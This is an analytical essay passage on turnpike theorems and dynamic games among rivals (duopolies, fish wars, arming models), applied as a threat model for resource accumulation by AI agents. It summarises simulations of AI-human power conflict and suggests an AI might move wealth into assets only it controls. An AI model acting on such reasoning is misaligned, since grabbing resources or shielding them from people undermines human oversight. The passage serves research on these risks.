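Roughly, when stocks go up, the value of a further unit goes down. Rivals have no common u. The mathematician J. B. Rosen's condition for games, called strict diagonal concavity, replaces it with each agent's own payoff:

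Σ (x_i − y_i)·[∂π_i/∂x_i(x) − ∂π_i/∂x_i(y)] < 0.

The condition is named after the diagonal of a table that lists the derivative of every agent's payoff with respect to every agent's stock. It uses only the diagonal entries, which are the derivatives of each agent's payoff with respect to its own stock. The simplest version, used here, gives all agents equal weight.

In the duopoly, suppose the two firms' capital stocks differ by d_1 and d_2 between x and y. The sum is then −2(d_1² + b·d_1·d_2 + d_2²), which is always negative if b is between −2 and 2. For the sum to always be negative, a firm's own capital must therefore affect its marginal profit more than its rival's capital does.

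The condition leads to a turnpike by a route much like Radner's. Let p_i be what one more unit of its own capital is worth to firm i, and ignore discounting for the moment. Each firm invests until the last unit of investment costs p_i. Take two equilibria of the duopoly that differ in their starting stocks or their final goals, and write Δ for the difference between them at a given time. The equations for capital and for p_i then give

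d/dt Σ Δp_i·ΔK_i = Σ (Δp_i)²/c − Σ ΔK_i·Δ(∂π_i/∂K_i).

Strict diagonal concavity makes the right-hand side positive whenever the two equilibria differ, so the sum on the left keeps rising. But if the stocks and the values p_i stay within fixed bounds, the sum can rise only by a limited amount, however long the game lasts, so the two equilibria can be far apart for only a limited time. Cohen and Zitridis base their proof on a comparison of this kind. With discounting, the right-hand side has an extra term that may be negative, so the argument works only if agents are patient enough or payoffs are concave enough.

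Carlson and Haurie's *A Turnpike Theory for Infinite Horizon Open-Loop Competitive Processes* (1994) uses strict diagonal concavity to prove that a unique equilibrium exists and that it converges to the turnpike. Total payoffs may be infinite in an endless game without discounting, so Carlson and Haurie compare plans by overtaking. An agent's plan is a best reply if no other plan eventually gets ahead of it and stays ahead by some fixed amount.

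Strict diagonal concavity implies that each agent's payoff is concave in its own stock, so it still rules out increasing returns. But it doesn't require the agents' total payoff to be concave. When b is 1.5, a single owner of both firms should put all its capital into one of them, and which one depends on where the capital is at the start. But the rivals converge on 2.70 units each from any starting stocks, so having two optimisers instead of one restores start independence here.

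The condition fails if rivals hurt each other too much. When b is 3, there is still a steady equilibrium with equal stocks, but there are also two in which one firm holds 4.55 units and the other holds none. Which equilibrium the firms reach can depend on who starts ahead or on which firm each expects to win.

### Recent theorems

A reviewer of the 1986 paper wondered whether its theorems would extend to more than two firms. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 do cover many agents, and most give a more exact kind of estimate than the older work. At time t in a game of length T, the distance from the turnpike is at most

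K·(e^(−λt) + e^(−λ(T−t))),

where K and λ are constants that don't depend on T. The first term measures how much the starting point still matters and the second how much the end already does.

Sun, Wu and Yuan (2026), in *Turnpike Property of Nonzero-Sum Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, proved this for agents that all act on the same stocks. The stocks respond linearly to what the agents do, and each agent's costs are quadratic. The theorem has three conditions:

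- No agent's costs may reward extreme stocks, and each agent's own effort must be costly.
- A matrix built from the technology and the costs must stay invertible at every horizon. This guarantees exactly one open-loop equilibrium.
- The equations for the stocks and their values must contain the right number of growing and fading components, and none that does neither.

The turnpike solves a one-period problem. Each agent chooses the steady state that gives it the highest payoff, taking the others' efforts as given. Payoffs at the final date don't appear in this problem.

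Sun and colleagues give an example that violates only the third condition. Two agents with identical costs have to offset a constant outside push on a stock. The one-period problem determines their total effort but not how they divide it, so it has infinitely many solutions and neither agent's effort has a unique turnpike. AI agents that share a task might face a similar problem if their payoffs don't determine who does the work.

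Cohen and Zitridis dropped the assumption of quadratic costs. Their agents can all differ and can affect each other strongly, and random shocks hit each agent's stock. The main conditions are that each agent's own running costs are strongly convex and that the parts of the costs that depend on everybody's stocks satisfy a version of the diagonal condition. They proved that the game has one equilibrium, and that as the horizon grows it approaches a limit that doesn't depend on what the agents want at the end. Because of the shocks, the stocks never come to rest, but the probability of finding them at each level settles.

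In both these theorems the equilibrium is unique, so the turnpike applies to every equilibrium. *Turnpike Properties in Linear Quadratic Gaussian N-Player Differential Games* (Cohen and Jian, 2025) proves less. For agents that observe only their own stocks, it constructs one equilibrium and proves that this equilibrium has a turnpike, but it doesn't rule out other equilibria. Under stronger conditions, its turnpike estimate is the same for any number of agents, so adding rivals doesn't slow convergence.

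*The local Turnpike Property in Mean Field Control and Games* (2025) concerns games with so many agents that each responds only to the distribution of all the others. It proves that at least one solution stays near a given stationary state if the game starts and ends near it. This is much weaker evidence for the analogy, because agents that start or finish elsewhere might never approach that state.

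Hall, Dörfler and Faulwasser (2025), in *System-Theoretic Analysis of Dynamic Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, allow agents to limit each other's options as well as their payoffs, as when several users share a power line. Their condition, strict dissipativity, works like a value loss. There must be some measure Λ of the current stocks such that, in every period of an equilibrium,

change in Λ ≤ (total cost − total cost at the turnpike) − penalty for distance from the turnpike.

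Adding this up over all periods limits how long an equilibrium can stay away from the turnpike if its total cost is not much higher than the cost of staying on the turnpike throughout. The theorem covers every such equilibrium.

Hall and colleagues apply the condition only to equilibria because it would be far too strict if it covered all feasible plans. The rivals' steady state would then also have to minimise their total cost, which it generally doesn't. In the duopoly, for example, the steady state is 3.13, but total cost is lowest at 2.38. Because of this restriction, checking the condition requires knowing a lot about the equilibria first, so the condition is better for explaining why a turnpike exists than for predicting which games have one. Hall and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that a turnpike implies strict dissipativity if the steady state locally minimises cost.

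They also show how to remove the final departure from the turnpike. Each agent's payoff must include the final stocks, valued at exactly what they are worth to that agent on the turnpike. In the duopoly, neither firm would leave the turnpike if both received about 3.13 for each unit they held at the end.

### Rivals who want only to win

Suppose each firm in the duopoly wants to maximise the difference between its own profit and its rival's, which makes the game zero-sum. Each firm then benefits from the harm its expansion does to its rival, and this benefit exactly offsets the amount by which the rival's capital reduces the value of that expansion. Each firm therefore builds 4.55 units, as though it had no rival. The price falls to 0.91, and each firm's yearly profit falls from 11.2 to 3.1.

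If only firm 1 has this goal and firm 2 wants ordinary profit, firm 1 still builds 4.55 units and firm 2 cuts back to 2.48. An agent that cares about relative standing can therefore harm others a lot even when its rivals don't share that goal.

*Turnpike properties for zero-sum stochastic linear quadratic differential games* (2025) proves a turnpike theorem for games of this type in which conditions also switch at random between regimes, such as booms and slumps. The payoff must be sufficiently convex in the actions of the agent that wants to lower it, and sufficiently concave in those of the agent that wants to raise it. The stocks must also decay to zero if neither agent acts. The equilibrium is again unique.

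Convexity may not be essential in zero-sum games. *Constrained Games Without Convexity–Concavity Assumptions* (Zaslavski, 2017) shows that approximate solutions still have a turnpike structure without it, and that they depend mainly on the payoff over any sufficiently long horizon.

The next table shows which equilibria each result covers.

| Result | Setting | Equilibria with a turnpike |
|---|---|---|
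| Fershtman and Muller, 1984 | Two firms, no final date | At least one |
| Fershtman and Muller, 1986 | Two firms, no final date | Every one |
| *A Turnpike Theory for Infinite Horizon Open-Loop Competitive Processes* | Rivals with strictly diagonally concave payoffs | The only one |
| Cohen and Jian | Many agents, quadratic costs, private information | The one they construct |
| Hall and colleagues | Many agents with shared constraints | Every one whose total cost is low enough |
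| Sun and colleagues | Two or more agents acting on shared stocks | The only one |
| Cohen and Zitridis | Many different agents with random shocks | The only one |

If a game has several equilibria and only one of them has a turnpike, we can't predict that the agents will approach the turnpike just from knowing every agent's goal and technology.

### The four tests for committed rivals

The agents' goals for the end of the path don't affect its middle, so the theorems support goal independence in Samuelson's sense. Their goals along the way matter more than a lone planner's would, because each agent's target stock also depends on its rival's payoff. Suppose firm 2 finds a more profitable use for its capital, so that its a rises from 10 to 15. Its stock rises from 3.13 to 5.99, and firm 1's falls to 1.82, though nothing about firm 1 has changed. If firm 2's a reached 22, firm 1 would hold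 nothing. If firm 2 instead became very impatient, with a discount rate of 100 percent a year, firm 1's stock would rise to 3.61.

The turnpike still exists, then, but an observer can't work out where it is from the technology alone. To predict how much computing power one large AI agent would acquire, the observer would need to know what the other large agents were trying to do. Prediction is easier if the agents want only profit and can borrow and lend freely, because by Fisher's separation theorem their investment then doesn't depend on what they will spend the money on.

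Start independence holds whenever the diagonal condition holds and the agents are patient enough. Rivalry can even help, because a firm that is behind gains more from its next unit of capital than a firm that is ahead. This result depends on diminishing returns to each firm's own capital, so it would not apply to AI developers if each additional computer were more useful the more they already had.

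These games only weakly support accumulation first. The firms build quickly, but they stop at a moderate stock and earn profits from it for most of the horizon, as Ramsey's planner would. A rival doesn't make a profit-seeking firm build more than it would alone. An agent that values only its final stocks would instead keep accumulating. Suppose two agents each run their own two-good economy, and each wants to own as large a share as possible of all the goods at the end. Since the rival's plan is fixed, an agent can increase its share only by owning more, so both should follow the von Neumann ray until the last period. With commitment, the original theorem therefore also holds for agents that care only about beating each other, as long as neither can interfere with the other's production.

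The analogy captures costs to others better here than it did in a competitive market. At the rivals' steady state, the last unit of firm 1's capital earns firm 1 about 0.63 a year and costs firm 2 about 3.13, even though firm 1 takes nothing from firm 2 and breaks no agreement. Customers gain from the lower price, so the harm falls on competitors and not on everybody. The harm also depends on the sign of b. If each firm's capital made the other's more profitable, with b at −0.5, each would hold 5.88 units, more than it would hold alone, and each would benefit if the other were larger.

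All these figures probably understate the harm that rivals do, because an agent has no reason to build extra capacity just to deter rivals whose plans are fixed.

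## Rivals who react, pre-empt or seize

When rivals watch an agent's stocks and respond, the agent may benefit from building more than it needs, because that makes them build less. But saving may not be worthwhile, because rivals may take part of what it saves. Which effect is larger depends on who can take what. Rivals tend to save too little of a stock they share, and too much when private capital deters others. If they can seize each other's wealth, they also use some of it to fight.

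### Rules instead of plans

A Markov-perfect equilibrium is a set of rules that give each agent's action at every possible level of the stocks. Each rule must be the best reply to the others from every starting point, including stocks the agents would never reach if they all followed their rules. The rules depend only on current stocks, so an agent can't reward or punish a rival for past behaviour unless that behaviour affected the current stocks.

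Figuières (2004), in *Markov interactions in a class of dynamic games*, distinguishes two ways an investment affects the future. It changes the stocks directly, and it changes what rivals do once they see the new stocks. A committed agent considers only the direct effect, while an agent in a Markov-perfect equilibrium considers both.

### The fish war

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) models countries that fish in the same waters. If the fleets leave x units of fish in the sea, the stock at the start of the next period is x^α, with α below 1. Each country's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its own catch, and it discounts future satisfaction by a factor of β per period.

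A sole owner should leave a fraction αβ of the stock in the sea each period. Two countries that respond to the current stock leave only

αβ/(2 − αβ).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.96, an unfished stock would approach 1 unit. Fishing leads to these steady states, where the last row extends the same calculation to ten countries:

| | Share left in the sea | Steady stock | Total catch per period |
|---|---|---|---|
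| Sole owner | 48% | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Two reacting rivals | 32% | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Ten reacting rivals | 8% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

If the two rivals start from the sole owner's stock, each catches 0.164 units in the first period, more than the 0.125 each would get by splitting the sole owner's catch. But each rival's catch eventually falls to 0.108 units.

Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, show that two countries that commit to their catches in advance leave 48 percent of the stock, as a sole owner would. A country that leaves a fish in the sea can then catch all the extra fish that result, because the other country's catches are fixed. When the countries can react to the stock, each takes 34 percent of any addition to it, so the other saves as though its discount factor were 0.63 instead of 0.96. Commitment works this well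 only because neither country's catch affects the price the other gets; in the previous section's duopoly, committed firms still harmed each other.

Long, Shimomura and Takahashi (1997), in *Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games*, prove a more general version for shared stocks with constant returns to scale. If each agent takes a fixed share of the stock, reacting rivals follow the same path as committed rivals with higher discount rates. In their main example, the increase in an agent's discount rate equals the rate at which the others deplete the stock. An agent that discounts the future by 2 percent a year, and whose rivals take 5 percent of the stock a year, behaves as though it discounted by 7 percent, so an observer could mistake a patient agent for an impatient one.

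This effect can make a growing stock shrink. Suppose that whatever the agents leave grows by 6 percent each period, without limit, and their discount factor is 0.96. Committed rivals leave 96 percent of the stock, so it grows by 1.8 percent per period. Reacting rivals leave 92 percent, so it shrinks by 2.2 percent. Amir and Nannerup point out that this reversal occurs only at moderate growth rates, here between about 4 and 8 percent. Above that range, the stock grows even when rivals react, and below it, the stock shrinks even when they commit.

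### Wealth that others can withdraw

Agents may also be able to move wealth out of a shared stock into something less productive but private. Tornell and Velasco use this possibility in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Economic Growth* (1992) to explain why people in poor countries with weak property rights send money to bank accounts in rich ones. They find that the private option may make the tragedy of the commons less severe.

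Suppose two patient agents share a fund that earns 10 percent a year, and each can move money into a private account that earns 4 percent. If one agent withdraws 6 percent of the fund every year, money the other leaves in the fund earns it only 4 percent, the same as its private account, so it has no reason to withdraw faster or slower. In equilibrium both withdraw 6 percent, and the fund shrinks by 2 percent a year even though it earns much more than the private accounts. If the private accounts earned 7 percent, each agent would withdraw only 3 percent, and the fund would grow by 4 percent a year.

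This calculation holds whatever the agents want the money for. Two agents that wanted the largest possible stock on a distant date would have the same reason to pull wealth out of its most productive use. The path along the von Neumann ray in the turnpike proof still exists, but neither agent can count on keeping the proceeds. An AI agent that expected people or other agents to take its machines might prefer a less productive asset that only it could control.

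### Rivals who save too much

The countries in the fish war each take a constant share of the stock, but other rules can also form an equilibrium. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, found an equilibrium in which rivals use a shared resource too *little*. Akao and Sorger (2012), in *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, explain that the stock in that equilibrium ends up above the level that would be best for everyone. Rules with thresholds can produce this kind of restraint because a smaller stock would set off heavier harvesting by the other agents. Dutta and Sundaram also proved that every Markov-perfect equilibrium of these games leaves the agents worse off than they could be.

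Gerhard Sorger's *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* (1998) comes closest to a turnpike theorem. If the resource is productive enough, there are infinitely many equilibria. They all lead to overexploitation, but some keep the stock as close as one likes to the efficient level for as long as one likes. However, the theorem doesn't imply that rivals will choose an equilibrium that stays near the efficient level. With enough rivals, harvesting as fast as possible is also an equilibrium.

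For nearly any smooth path of the stocks, Akao and Sorger construct a game with fairly standard assumptions in which reacting rivals follow that path. The construction may need very impatient agents (in an example with erratic behaviour, the discount factor is about 0.01), so it is weak evidence that patient agents could follow any such path. But an observer who knows only that agents are rational and respond to stocks can predict almost nothing about where the stocks will go.

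Reacting can even remove a critical stock, the threshold below which capital runs down to zero. *Capital accumulation games with a non-concave production function* (Dockner and Nishimura, 2005) models two agents who consume from one capital stock with S-shaped production. If they commit to their consumption in advance, there is such a threshold. If they react, the stock approaches a single steady state above zero wherever it starts. Akao and Sorger note that reacting rivals in this model may preserve a stock that cooperating agents would do best to use up.

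How much rivals overuse a stock also depends on how hard it is to harvest. Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2018), in *Harvesting the Commons*, find that people don't destroy an unmanaged commons if the population is small relative to harvesting costs, and may even use it optimally. Cheap automated labour would lower those costs, which might endanger commons that are safe today.

### Capital that deters rivals

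When each agent owns its own capital, reacting usually changes the incentives in the other direction. In the duopoly of the previous section, each firm with a committed rival settled at 3.13 units of capital. If both firms instead follow linear rules that respond to current stocks, each settles at 3.37 units, and its yearly profit falls from 11.2 to 10.4. An extra unit of one firm's capital makes the other invest about 0.11 units less per year. Each firm therefore builds more capital to discourage its rival's investment, but because both do so, neither gains an advantage.

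Figuières proves that the structure of the payoffs determines whether reacting makes competition fiercer or milder than commitment would. Reacting makes it fiercer if agents invest less when a rival's stock is larger, and milder if they invest more. Models of firms' production capacity tend to be of the first kind. Some models of arms races are of the second kind, because each country cares about the difference between its weapons and its rival's. A country that expects its rival to match whatever it builds has less to gain from building.

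Pre-emption is stronger when investment is irreversible, because a rival has to treat what a firm has built as permanent. The economist Michael Spence described in 1979 how a firm that enters a new market early can build enough capacity to limit a later rival. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole worked out the Markov-perfect version in 1983.

Suppose the duopoly's capital never wears out and nobody can sell it. Financing each unit costs 1 a year, so firm i earns K_i(9 − K_i − K_j). Each firm can add at most one unit a year, and both care only about their long-run profits.

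| | Firm 1's capital | Firm 2's capital | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both commit to plans | 3.00 | 3.00 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Both react, and firm 1 starts 1 unit ahead | 3.67 | 2.67 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| Both react, and firm 1 starts 2.25 units ahead | 4.50 | 2.25 | 10.1 | 5.1 |
| Both react, but stop early | 2.25 | 2.25 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

In the second row, firm 1 builds past the 3.17 units that would be its best reply to firm 2's final stock, because firm 2 would build more if firm 1 stopped sooner. The head start therefore lasts forever, whereas committed firms would both have ended with 3 units. This requires capital that never wears out. In the earlier duopoly, where a tenth of the capital wears out each year, reacting firms still converge, and a head start shrinks by 24 percent a year.

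The last row is also an equilibrium. Suppose both firms stop at 2.25 units, and each will resume building as soon as the other does. Neither gains by resuming, since both would end with 3 units and a profit of 9. Fudenberg and Tirole described threats of this sort. The same technology and goals can therefore lead to either pre-emption or restraint.

Dockner, Nishimura and Plank also find several Markov-perfect equilibria among firms with private capital. In one, the firms behave just as they would under commitment, but others can be much more complicated. Chevalier-Roignant and Trigeorgis, in *Preemptive Capacity Investment under Uncertainty*, argue that firms may have less incentive to overinvest when demand is uncertain and they can't undo their investments. For example, an AI developer that ordered ten years' worth of chips to scare off competitors would be stuck with them if better chips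 appeared.

### Production or fighting

In the cases so far, an agent could only reduce the value of a rival's private capital. If it can seize that capital, it has to choose between producing and fighting. Jack Hirshleifer and Stergios Skaperdas developed the standard models of this choice in the 1990s.

A simple version has N agents with R units of resources each. Agent i puts f_i into fighting and the rest into production. All output goes into a common pot, and agent i gets the share

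f_i^m / (f_1^m + … + f_N^m).

The exponent m measures how decisive fighting is. An agent should arm until the last unit of arms captures as much as it costs the agent in lost production. When the agents are equal, the fraction of resources that each puts into fighting is

m(N − 1) / (1 + m(N − 1)).

| Decisiveness of fighting (m) | Two agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 69% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% |

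Additional agents make matters worse because each one bears a smaller part of the loss when it stops producing.

Poorer agents put a larger share of their resources into fighting. Suppose m is 0.25 and two agents have 10 and 2 units. Each puts 1.2 units into fighting, which is 12 percent of the richer agent's resources and 60 percent of the poorer one's. They split the remaining 9.6 units equally, so the poorer agent more than doubles what it had. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The effect depends on all output being open to seizure, and would be weaker if the richer agent could protect most of its wealth.

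Skaperdas showed in 1992 that agents may choose not to arm, even in a single encounter, if fighting is ineffective enough. When they do, the agent that contributes less to production tends to end up with more power, since it gives up less output by arming. Hirshleifer argued in 1995 that a standoff without any authority is fragile and lasts only if extra fighting brings strongly diminishing returns and everybody earns enough to survive. Otherwise one side may come to dominate.

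These agents consider only current income. *A Dynamic Model of Conflict and Appropriation* (Eggert, Itaya and Mino, 2010) models agents who look ahead. Each agent divides its time between adding to a lasting common stock and fighting for control of it. The model has exactly one Markov-perfect equilibrium. In the long run, agents may both add to the stock and fight over it, and they fight less if fighting is less effective, luck matters more, the stock lasts longer or they are more patient.

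Suppose there are two agents, a tenth of the stock wears out each year, and m is 0.25. To allow for luck, each agent's fighting counts as 0.1 more than it is. Agents that discount the future by 10 percent a year spend 34 percent of their time fighting. That share falls to 27 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent and to about 20 percent at 1 percent. Even the most patient agents hold a stock about a fifth smaller than if nobody fought.

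But patience can also lead to more conflict, as in a two-period model by Skaperdas and Constantinos Syropoulos that Eggert and colleagues cite. Whoever gains more in the first period is stronger in the second, so concern for the future makes agents fight harder from the start. The Skaperdas and Syropoulos model seems the better guide to an agent whose wealth compounds, while the model of Eggert and colleagues fits cases where the agents build something together.

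The timing of attacks also matters for an agent on a turnpike. If nobody can attack before a known final date, the agent should grow first and arm at the end, when it can make more arms from the same starting stock. If an attack could come at any time and the agent can't make arms quickly, it needs to hold them throughout. Suppose it keeps half of its stock as arms, which last but produce nothing, and the other half doubles each period. Its total stock then grows by a factor of 1.5 each period instead of 2. The agent still has a turnpike, but a slower one that includes weapons. Agents with different final goals would have the same reason to hold those weapons.

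### Does competition favour agents that accumulate?

Even if few agents start out wanting to accumulate, those that do might end up with most of the resources. *The AI Industrial Explosion* considers two equally large countries whose capital could grow by 0.80 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the second's output after two years. Binder argues that firms competing for markets and individuals competing for position could overtake less aggressive investors in the same way. At these rates, an agent that reinvested everything and began with 1 percent of the total capital would own more than half after about 12 years.

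This argument that competition favours accumulation assumes that agents keep what they save. When property is insecure, as in the fish war, competition favours grabbing instead. Suppose one country catches only 26 percent of the stock, half of what a sole owner would catch. The other country's best reply is to catch 38 percent. In the steady state, the restrained country gets 0.092 units per period and the other gets 0.137, compared with 0.108 each if neither held back. If catches paid for new boats, the restrained fleet would gradually disappear.

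Both could happen in space. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson argued that one can predict how interstellar colonists at the frontier would behave without knowing what they originally wanted. The colonists who reach new places first leave the most descendants there, so selection at the frontier would come to determine how long colonists stay in each place, how many ships they launch and how fast the ships travel. Colonists who stopped to conserve resources or enjoy them would fall behind. Those at the frontier may waste resources to move faster, because whatever they leave behind helps whoever comes next.

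Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that this selection need not eliminate other values, because colonists lose little by delaying consumption. Those who care about the distant future can expand as fast as those who care only about expanding, then spend their resources on what they value once the frontier has moved on. The same logic applies in the turnpike theorem, where spending on the final goal also comes late.

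Shulman's argument seems right for agents that can postpone their goals. Among these agents, selection would remove impatience but leave final goals as varied as before. Selection would still work against agents that care about what happens along the way, including those that would slow down to avoid harming somebody. The argument also assumes that an agent's values survive a very long delay and that the competition eventually ends. If the region behind the frontier were never secure, its owners would have to keep devoting resources to defence and might never get to enjoy what they own.

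### Power in simulated worlds

In most of the models above, the agents want the same scarce thing. In 2022, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo tested whether agents with unrelated goals would also come into conflict. They simulated two agents, representing a human and an AI system, that could move around a small grid. Harris and Suo drew many reward functions at random, with each agent's reward depending on both agents' positions.

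The human agent learned first, against an AI agent that moved randomly. Harris and Suo then kept the human agent's behaviour fixed while the AI agent learned its best reply, to represent an AI system that learns much faster than people do. They extended the approach of Turner and colleagues to two agents, measuring the power of a position by how well an agent could do from there on average over the random goals.

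When the two agents always had identical goals, positions that gave one more power generally gave the other more too. When their goals were unrelated, positions that gave the AI agent more power tended to give the human agent less. Harris and Suo concluded that unrelated goals are enough to make agents compete for power by default.

The experiments show an agent's effect on another agent, which the single-planner theorems don't cover. But part of the conflict comes from the design. Each agent's reward depended on the other's position, so nearly every agent had a reason to want the other in a particular place. The agents also had nothing to accumulate, so the experiments don't test whether they would build up stocks before pursuing their goals. The agents were exact optimisers with random goals on a tiny grid, so the results are an early illustration and not evidence about today's AI systems.

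### Agreements among rivals

Rivals who remember past behaviour may be able to avoid most of these losses. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, added memory to the fish war. The two countries agree on a smaller catch, and if either exceeds it, both go back to the Markov-perfect equilibrium forever.

In the numerical example, the two countries can agree to fish as a sole owner would, with each catching 0.125 units per period. A country that cheats can catch 0.185 units in the first period and 0.141 in the next, but after that it catches less than 0.125, and its catch eventually falls to 0.108. With a discount factor of 0.96, cheating leaves the country worse off overall. It would benefit from cheating if the discount factor fell below about 0.55. Patience therefore helps sustain an agreement, as long as each side notices quickly when the other cheats.

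Rules that respond only to current stocks can have some of the same effects. Jaakkola and Wagener (2026), in *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games*, study countries whose emissions add to one stock of carbon. Earlier economists had concentrated on an equilibrium with linear rules, in which each country emits more because it expects the others to emit less as carbon builds up. The paper finds all the equilibria in which the countries use the same rule, including rules that jump at certain levels of the stock. In continuous time, the equation for the stock may have no ordinary solution when a rule jumps, and then nobody can calculate the payoffs. The paper solves this problem for games with a single stock.

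In the best equilibria, countries hold the carbon stock steady at a low level. If one country pushes the stock above that level, all of them emit more, and the stock gradually rises much higher. This prospect deters each country from emitting more in the first place. In a calibrated example, the best equilibrium closes between 50 and 100 percent of the welfare gap between the linear equilibrium and full cooperation. Jaakkola and Wagener therefore suggest that climate negotiations are more about choosing a good equilibrium than about dividing a small gain.

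Once carbon has passed the threshold, all the countries might prefer to drop the threat and negotiate again, and expecting this would weaken the threat. Jaakkola and Wagener acknowledge that all their equilibria have this problem from some starting points. There are also very bad equilibria, in which every country emits heavily because none could stop the rise in carbon alone.

Amir and Nannerup suggest commitment instead. A regulator could require every user of a resource to submit a complete schedule of catches and fine anyone who departs from their schedule. No user would gain by cheating alone, because the best reply to fixed schedules is also a fixed schedule. This works only if the users affect each other through the resource and not through prices, and if nothing unexpected happens to the stock. It also requires a regulator that everyone obeys, which rival countries usually lack.

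AI companies that wanted to agree on capability limits for their systems would face a similar problem. They would need a measure of progress that rivals can check and can't easily game, and they would need to detect breaches soon enough to respond.

### The four tests for rivals who react

Agents with almost any goal have reason to withdraw wealth from an insecure fund, deter a competitor or arm against a neighbour, but they won't necessarily follow the same path. How much they do depends on how rivals will respond, and there are often several equilibria. Two groups of agents with identical goals and technology could end up differently, one in an arms race and the other in a truce, so knowing every agent's goal might not be enough to predict what they would hold.

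Whether the starting point matters in the long run depends on how long capital lasts and whether agents can reverse their investments. In the fish war, the stock approaches the same level from any positive start. Firms whose machines wear out also converge. If capital is permanent, a small head start can give one firm a larger share forever, even with diminishing returns. These firms differ from the committed firms only in their ability to respond, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that ability.

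Whether agents accumulate first also depends on whether their resources are private or shared. Agents that can keep and defend what they save have an extra reason to build early, both to deter rivals and to avoid falling behind. Agents that share a stock have reason to take from it sooner, even if they care only about a distant date. An agent may also spend most of the horizon preparing to fight, building up things that help it grow or reach its final goal only by stopping others from taking what it has.

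These models match the harm to others described in arguments about dangerous AI much better than the original theorem does. Pre-emption is meant to lower a rival's profit, and seizing takes its wealth directly. Agents can cause harm without being hostile, as in the fishing model, where each country cares only about its own catch. But patient agents that can observe each other and respond in time can often avoid this harm by sustaining an agreement, although an agent strong enough to win quickly might have little reason to join one.
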